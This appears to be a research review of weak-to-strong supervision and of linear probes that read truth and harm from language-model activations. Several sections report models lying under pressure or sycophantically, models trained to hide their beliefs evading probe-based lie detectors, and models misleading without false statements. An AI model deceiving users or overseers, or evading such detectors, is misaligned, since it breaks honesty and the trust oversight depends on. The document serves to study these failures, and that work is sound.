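# Linear representations of truth and harm as a basis for training safety traits from weak labels

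## Weak labels, linear probes and the argument that joins them

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, a neural network that has learned only to continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually using labels from people, who mark answers as right or wrong or pick the better of two. The model learns to produce more of what they approved. Much of what developers call safety, including being truthful and avoiding harm, comes from post-training.

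The labels used to train models contain mistakes, and they will probably contain more as models take on work that people cannot check. For example, a person who cannot follow a million lines of code cannot reliably label it as safe or unsafe to run. Some researchers nevertheless expect faulty labels to be enough to train traits like truthfulness, because very simple classifiers can separate true statements from false ones, and harmful content from harmless, using only the numbers a language model computes as it reads. If a model already represents these distinctions, a supervisor only has to indicate which one to apply, not teach it, and labels that are often wrong might be good enough for that.

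### The weak-to-strong experiment

No one can yet test how well people would supervise models far more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), instead had a small model supervise a large one, with the small model standing in for the fallible human. For any task with known answers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it (that is, train it further) on correct labels for the task. This is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on test questions is the weak score.
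2. Let the weak supervisor label a fresh set of examples, ones it did not train on. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels alone. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

The experimenters then score all three models against the correct answers, which the student has never seen. They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

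PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 78%. The student has recovered 18 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student that equalled its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, one that reached 90% would have a PGR of 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR. On at least 18 of every 100 test questions, the student in this example must be right where its supervisor is wrong, even though it trained only on that supervisor's labels.

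Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language classification tasks, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, PGR stayed above 0.2 even when the gap between supervisor and student was very wide, and it often passed 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when the two models were similar in size.

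The researchers added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, including those that contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. This is some evidence that the student was already capable of better performance and that training on the weak labels had limited it.

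The study points out two ways the stand-in differs from the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas today's large models have not been specifically trained to predict small models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a bigger danger later than it is in these experiments. Second, the large models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly. Knowledge that appeared in the training text may be easier to bring out than knowledge the model inferred. A side experiment with images partly addresses this second concern. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised simple classifiers on top of DINO, a vision model pretrained without classification labels, and PGR was still around 0.5.

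### Reading a concept off a model's activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and computes the next layer's lists from the current ones. Each list typically contains several thousand numbers. Training pushes the activations towards whatever values help the model predict text, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for.

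In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used true sentences such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and false ones such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They fed each sentence to a language model and recorded the activations at a middle layer over the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. For LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized model from Meta, they used the fifteenth layer. Each sentence becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many sentences give a cloud of true points and a cloud of false ones. If a flat boundary can separate the clouds, the model represents the distinction linearly, and the direction from the false side to the true side is a truth direction.

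A linear probe is a classifier trained to find this boundary. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the statement as true if the total is above zero. The total is w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can fit the weights from labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method, which subtracts the average of the false points from the average of the true points and uses the difference as w.

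Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands, and they average (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. The probe's weights are the difference between these averages, (2, 0), and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new sentence has activations (2.6, 5). Subtracting the midpoint gives (0.6, 4), and multiplying by the weights gives 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 4 = 1.2. The total is positive, so the probe classes the sentence as true. The second activation is unusually large, but it doesn't affect the result because its average is the same for true and false sentences.

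Linear probes are older than today's language models. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced them for image recognition and fitted a separate probe to each layer. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, because probes take readings without changing the network. They also explained why the probe should be linear. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, because it computes everything from what the earlier layer passed on, but it can make that information easier to use. For example, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw code contain the same information, but a person can readily recognize the lion only in the photograph. Because a linear probe can only draw a flat boundary, it tests whether the network has already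 arranged the information so that such a boundary can separate the classes.

A successful probe shows that someone can decode a concept from a model's activations, but it does not show that the model uses the concept. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network for handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers still cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Truthfulness, honesty and harmlessness

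Truthfulness and honesty are different traits, and the weak-to-strong argument may work for only one of them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definitions, under which a system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An honest system can therefore say false things when it is mistaken, and a system can lie even when it is well informed. Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, while checking honesty means comparing it with what the system believes.

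What "belief" means for a language model is contentious. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards another answer, provided it answers related questions consistently. For example, a model lies if it correctly puts the United States poverty rate in 2020 at 11.4% when asked neutrally, but writes 4% in a press release for a client who wants a low figure. On about 1,500 cases designed to create this kind of pressure, no model reported in the paper was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, the accuracy of beliefs tended strongly to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

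According to *Representation Engineering* (2023), a model can state a falsehood because it holds a mistaken belief or because it fails to convey a correct one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Ren and colleagues partly address this by using neutral questions to find out what the model believes, but this works only as long as the model answers them sincerely. A truth direction would offer a second way to check the model's beliefs, if it tracks them.

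The labels in a weak-to-strong experiment do not distinguish the two causes. Burns and colleagues define honesty in a footnote just as Evans and colleagues do, but when they list the capabilities they want to elicit from a superhuman model, they describe honesty as whether a given statement is true or false. A supervisor who marks statements true or false is labeling truth, and training on those labels could produce a model that sorts statements very well but does not report what it has found. Honesty checks carry a risk too. Evans and colleagues warn that if a system is rewarded for a falsehood and must also pass honesty checks, it has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood.

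Harmlessness is defined more loosely than either. In Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues ask that an assistant not be offensive or discriminatory, that it politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, that it recognise disguised requests for such help where it can, and that it take care when its advice could have serious consequences. They acknowledge that what counts as harmful varies with people, culture, place and time. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers mostly let the workers who supplied preference labels interpret "harmless" as they saw fit. Harm labels can only be corrected against a standard that somebody has chosen, whereas a wrong label for the location of Chicago can be corrected against a fact.

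### The argument in four premises

The case for weak labels joins the training experiment to the findings about activations. Taken apart, it has four premises:

1. Encoding: strong models linearly encode whether a statement is true and whether content is harmful.
2. Match: the concepts they encode are the ones the supervisor wants.
3. Salience: training on weak labels settles on these concepts before it settles on rival patterns that fit the same labels, such as the supervisor's own errors.
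4. Use: once training is over, the model's behaviour depends on these concepts.

If all four hold, weak labels can be wrong about many individual cases as long as they identify the concept, because the strong model already represents it.

The central idea comes from Burns and colleagues, who reason that a strong pretrained model should already have good representations of the tasks that matter for safety, so we "simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means getting a model to apply knowledge it has, as opposed to teaching it something new. Their argument does not require the representations to be linear; the claim of linearity comes from the probing literature. Marks and Tegmark found evidence of linear truth representations in sufficiently large models, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings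 in Language Models*, treat such structure as established and ask how it arises. Linearity strengthens the case because a linear boundary is about the simplest thing that training could find.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, push the argument to its limit and use no outside labels at all. Pretrained models, they write, have already learned rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so post-training should not need to teach much about them. Their algorithm has a base model label a dataset by itself. It starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and favours label sets with a high value of

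U = α · P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions (two different answers to one sum, both marked correct), and α sets the balance between them. The thought behind P is that labels which predict one another probably express a single concept that the model already has. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, against 92.0% with correct labels. If a model can get that far with no pointing at all, a few errors in the pointing hardly seem to matter.

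The same study includes a test designed to fail. The researchers made a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than chance. Llama presumably encodes whether a poem mentions the sun, but encoding alone did not help because nothing in the instruction linked the sun to quality.

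Match can also fail where encoding looks secure. A probe fitted to sentences about cities might detect how strongly two names are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China", rather than whether the sentence is true, a possibility Marks and Tegmark take seriously. For harm, the supervisor may be applying a content policy, an organisation's written rule about which outputs count as harmful, and a model that learned about harm from ordinary text might classify some outputs differently. Burns and colleagues list something close to match among the assumptions of their plan. They suppose that a superhuman base model will contain a concept such as honesty, "extrapolated in the way we would endorse", and that the concept will be natural enough to the model for elicitation to be feasible. This assumption combines match with salience, though a model could satisfy either without the other.

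The argument depends mostly on salience. Suppose the supervisor labels 70% of examples correctly. The pattern "this statement is true" then agrees with 70% of the labels, while "this supervisor would call it true" agrees with all of them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, which by itself favors imitating the supervisor. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted its labels would end at a PGR of zero. The argument therefore requires the student to learn truth first, and training to stop or meet some resistance before the student shifts to imitation.

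Their results suggest that this often happens but is easily disrupted. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, so that the student could simply copy it, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A model can also learn something other than the supervisor's errors in place of the intended concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model to sort public statements by factual correctness, and almost every method they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They did not test weak-to-strong training, where the labels carry at least some information about the intended concept.

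People most often leave the premise of use unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious. This is the premise that the model acts on what it represents. It holds almost automatically in experiments with classification tasks, where the model's behaviour is simply its verdict on each example. But an assistant does more than give verdicts, and it can classify a request as harmful and still comply. In tests by Ren and colleagues, models that lied under pressure gave different answers when asked neutrally.

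If the argument is right, recovery should be good on the data that developers use to teach assistants to be helpful and harmless. In early work, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the human preference data behind ChatGPT. Newer results are harder to interpret. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on public chat preferences and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to Anthropic's own training of Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. An assistant trained with the label-free algorithm scored higher on safety than its counterpart trained on human labels, but lower on mathematics and code.

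Low recovery on preference and safety data might mean that harm is less salient to models than truth or correctness, or that the supervisor's concept of harm differs from the model's. It might also come from noise in the "correct" labels, or from how PGR behaves when the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor's performance.

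## How models linearly encode truth

For weak labels to bring out truth in general, a model has to separate true statements from false ones along much the same direction, whatever the subject and wording. Researchers test this by fitting a probe to one kind of statement, such as sentences about cities, and trying it on another. Their results support this for simple facts in capable models. The support is much weaker for claims that a model has to work out in several steps, and a probe that detects false factual statements often fails to detect lies.

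### Three ways to find a direction

Logistic regression and difference of means can find different directions from the same labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark explain why, and a made-up example shows the problem. Suppose a model has two activations that both depend on how formal a sentence is, which is unrelated to whether it is true. True statements have activations (1 + s, s) and false ones (−1 + s, s), where s measures formality and ranges from −3 to 3.

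The difference between the two averages is (2, 0), which is exactly how activations change when a statement goes from false to true. But it is a poor classifier, because a true statement with s = −2 has a first activation of −1 and is classified as false. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel s, so every true statement scores above zero and every false one below. But adding (1, −1) to a statement's activations would change its formality as well as its truth. Logistic regression can therefore classify a dataset better while showing less accurately how the model represents truth. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the two methods transferred to new datasets about equally well.

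*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. Burns also led the weak-to-strong study a year later.

1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". One of the two texts is true, but the method has no information about which.
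2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from each "No" text. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns activations into a probability of being true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, and choose the weights that minimise the average of

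L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both are 0.5. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here is 0.85, or "Yes".

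The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction represents true. A probe that gets every answer backwards can have an equally low loss, so Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the better result. A supervisor would have to make at least this choice, and poor labels would be enough to make it. Suppose the probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly, and the supervisor labels about 100 of them with a 40% chance of error on each. Choosing the version that agrees with more of the labels would be right about 98% of the time.

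Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the CCS probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with correct labels. The activations therefore held a good deal of linear information about the answers that CCS did not find. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% correct to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. They add that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the wrong answers may not have caused the drop.

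CCS also depends on truth being the most prominent difference left after step 3. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that some other feature may be more prominent, in which case CCS will find that one.

### Early tests and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, accuracy was above 95% whichever method they used to fit the probe. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false, so this is good evidence that they share a truth direction.

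However, a probe might only be detecting how likely a sentence is. Negated sentences help separate likelihood from truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about translations, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where likely sentences tend to be false. Likelihood alone therefore cannot explain how well the truth probes did.

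*The Geometry of Truth* tested only simple, uncontroversial statements, so it could not rule out that the direction it found represents a feature such as "commonly believed" instead of truth. This matters for weak supervision because common belief differs from truth on just the questions where human labels are unreliable.

A probe with thousands of weights could also find a boundary between true and false statements in any network, even an untrained one. To test this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025). They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored 1.0 with the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random one. The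 separation therefore comes from training, and Ravfogel and colleagues have reproduced it in a one-layer toy model.

The most influential early failure involved negation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model using affirmative statements about topics such as animals and cities. The probes were small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries as well as flat ones. They were right 81–83% of the time on statements about scientific facts, a topic outside the training data, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

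Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in others.

Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, for six topics and eight Llama models, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that low standard, the probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every topic with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which suggests that the 2023 result was partly due to the older model.

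### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation of the negation failure, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) test in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In this explanation, a model has a general truth direction, t_G, which distinguishes true from false for any sentence, and a polarity-dependent direction, t_P, which does so for affirmative sentences but gives the opposite reading for negated ones.

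A little algebra shows how this produces the failure. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In the simplest version of the account, truth adds the following to the activations:

τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

The product τ · p is 1 for "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated). It is −1 for "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So t_P tracks whether Paris is in the named country, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

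For affirmative sentences the expression reduces to τ(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained only on them will point along t_G + t_P. For negated sentences it reduces to τ(t_G − t_P). The probe's score for a negated sentence is then proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on them is at chance. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true, so it scores below chance.

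All of these cases occur in a single model. Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. But their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and became high only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

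Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. The formula predicts this sequence if t_G grows relative to t_P. Early layers seem to represent whether Paris and France belong together, and the effect of "not" seems to appear some layers later. Poulis and colleagues argue from this evidence that the pair of directions belongs to a transitional stage of processing and is not a general property of how models represent truth.

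However, the choice of layer cannot explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, and the model should have processed "not" long before those layers. Their result fits better with Bao and colleagues' finding that the two directions never fully align in less capable models.

### Truth that a model has to work out

A model can recall city locations. To find out what happens when it has to compute something instead, Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of statements that require progressively more steps.

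| Task | What checking it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
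| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Two of these are in Germany and one is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The subject stays the same from F0 to F5, so a model that has learned where the cities are has all the facts it needs for the harder tasks.

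When the researchers trained and tested probes on the same task, those for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and longer counts improved much later in the network, and some never became good. F3 behaves like recall because a model can check each city separately without counting. Probes got worse as soon as the list had three cities, and longer lists made them only slightly worse.

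Transfer broke down at the same point. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple city facts worked well on negations and conjunctions but badly on F4 and F5. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. So the activations contain some linear information about whether a count is correct, but in a different direction from the one the F3 probe learned. In arithmetic, even a probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The boundary between recall and counting appeared in all four Llama and Gemma models tested.

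The truth direction also depended on the prompt. In the experiments so far, the model read a statement without being asked about it. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the best direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the earlier one. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Probes trained on two-step sums had transferred only weakly to recalled facts, but with a question in the prompt they reached an average AUROC of 0.96. The question did not help probes trained on recalled facts transfer to counting. The same labeled sentences can therefore give different directions depending on whether the prompt asks for a judgment.

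The probes may fail on harder tasks because the model works out the answer but stores it in a form that a linear probe at the last token cannot read. In that case, there would still be an answer for weak labels to elicit. Or the model may never work out the answer while reading the statement, and the labels would have to teach it the task. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, so their experiments don't show which explanation is right. Their harder statements are also longer, which may account for some of the difficulty. The largest model they tested had about nine billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model, which would write out intermediate steps before answering.

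Results on ordinary questions are better. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, with 20 answers per question. About 55% of all the answers were correct. The probes classed 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct. The probes clearly helped identify correct answers, but they still accepted many wrong ones.

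### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Cities, sums and vocabulary are all matters of plain fact. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as the claim that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
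- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong.

A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, which is wider transfer than the earlier studies had shown. The fictional statements are false, or at least not true, of the real world, so the shared direction seems closer to "correct in the context" than to "true of the physical world".

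The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. This happened only 8.5% of the time, but that gave them enough lies for a dataset. They matched each lie with an honest case that used the same question and expert, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer.

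For what the study calls expectation-inverted lies, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expects falsehoods in this setup, the researchers counted true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five types of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. The result for inverted lies is odd because a probe that tracked literal truth would rank these examples backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked honesty, as the researchers define it here, would score near 1. A score close to 0.5 means the probes tracked neither consistently.

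Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did well on each. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single type of statement fails to find it. They think models have a spectrum of truth directions, from some that work in almost every domain to some that work in only one. To look for the domain-specific ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere.

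Joint training could succeed even if the model had no single concept of truth. The probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, and 8,192 dimensions leave plenty of room to combine several narrow directions into one that fits them all. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because steering the model along the general direction slightly worsened its preference for correct answers. They also warn that a probe trained on many kinds of deception may still miss new ones.

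The study found a close link between the angle separating two probes and how well one does on the other's data. The usual measure of an angle, cosine similarity, treats all dimensions alike. But the activations vary appreciably in fewer than 100 dimensions, and disagreements between probes in the remaining thousands make no practical difference. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which records how much they vary and which vary together:

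similarity = w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The strong link is less surprising given that the formula computes the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If probe B is almost perfect on those statements and probe A gives them similar scores, A must do well too. Still, the result shows that probes with a cosine similarity near zero can classify statements in nearly the same way, so earlier researchers who took right angles as proof of separate concepts of truth may have been misled.

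Post-training seems to make models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues trained probes on base models and the assistants made from them, using four of the five types of truth (all but the ethical one). On sycophantic lies, the probes scored 0.74 for the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 for their assistant versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same shift, though only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly. Developers may therefore find a more unified concept of truth in a base model than in a finished assistant, but even a score of 0.74 is well short of reliable detection.

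*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs than on models that lied because of a prompt. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models could reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe for false statements has no obvious reason to catch this kind of deception.

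### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the probes described so far classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. To represent such cases, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. They mixed these with statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

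Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the two-way probes abstain by adding a procedure that uses known examples to decide when a score is too uncertain to count. The probes, including the one Bürger and colleagues designed to deal with negation, still often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false. All of them also lost accuracy on a different subject.

The paper's own method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". It examines every token in a sentence, because the relevant evidence may appear before the final full stop. This method did better on both familiar and new subjects. The "true" and "false" probes did not point in exactly opposite directions, as they would if truth and falsehood were simply the two ends of one line.

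This last result may depend on the invented statements. Each probe has to separate one group from the other two, so the position of the "neither" group affects both directions. The "neither" probe might also be responding to unfamiliar names. The researchers accept that further checks are needed on whether statements about invented things can substitute for real gaps in knowledge. Their objection to two-way labels holds either way. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if a model has no information about Bissau, training it on the label "false" teaches it a new fact or teaches it to guess, because it has no existing judgment to elicit.

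### What a weak supervisor could point at

When a model has several truth directions, a set of labels picks out whichever mixture of them best separates the labelled examples. That mixture depends on which examples the supervisor gets wrong, so two sets of labels with the same overall accuracy can pick out different mixtures.

The account of negation makes this easy to calculate. Take a dataset with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, half of each kind true. Suppose the supervisor labels a fraction a of the affirmative statements correctly and a fraction b of the negated ones, with errors at random within each group. A difference-of-means probe trained on these labels will point along

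2(a + b − 1) · t_G + 2(a − b) · t_P

Labels from a supervisor who is right about 70% of both affirmative and negated statements give 0.8 · t_G, so the errors shorten the general truth direction without changing where it points. A supervisor who is right about 90% of affirmative statements but guesses on negated ones is also right 70% of the time overall, but those labels give 0.8 · t_G + 0.8 · t_P, the same direction as a probe trained on affirmative statements alone. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that probe would get negated statements backwards. In later layers, where t_P has faded, the two sets of labels would give almost the same direction.

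The calculation above only averages the model's activations, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights, so the numbers would not carry over directly. It still shows why the weak-label argument is plausible for simple facts. Random mistakes cancel out, and the later layers of a capable model have few competing directions that systematic mistakes could align with.

Sycophancy is harder to address, because correct labels for simple facts would help little. The direction they identify barely distinguishes sycophantic answers from honest ones, so the supervisor would also have to label examples of sycophancy. A supervisor who shares the user's mistaken belief will mark the sycophantic answer as correct, and training on that label will reward the model for giving it.

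## How models linearly encode harm and refusal

Requests for help with a crime are usually harmful, usually contain words such as "bomb" or "steal", and usually lead the assistant to refuse. A probe that separates these requests from harmless ones could therefore be detecting the harm, the words, or the upcoming refusal. The encoding premise requires it to detect harm, because a model that only recognised alarming words would have no concept of harm for a supervisor to pick out.

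The evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal is fairly good. But probes for harm often depend on wording, and the directions for different kinds of harm seem to overlap only partly.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few template tokens after a user's instruction to mark where the assistant's reply should start. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations of Llama and Qwen assistants at the last token of the instruction and at the last template token, just before the reply.

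Assistants usually decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so typical requests cannot show whether a model's activations reflect the harmfulness of a request or the model's response to it. Zhao and colleagues used typical requests to locate two clusters of activations, then looked at where harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had declined fell. At the end of the instruction, these exceptions fell closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, while at the end of the prompt they fell closer to requests that had received the same response.

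The harm direction runs from the harmless cluster to the harmful one at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than the exceptions because, as with truth probes, a low cosine similarity does not prove that two concepts are separate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares harm directions extracted from the same models in different ways, some of which are almost at right angles. Each direction still separated harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on activations collected the other way.

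Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They gave a model a harmless request, such as making a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction only made the model more likely to decline, it should have favoured "No", so this is good evidence that the direction represents harm.

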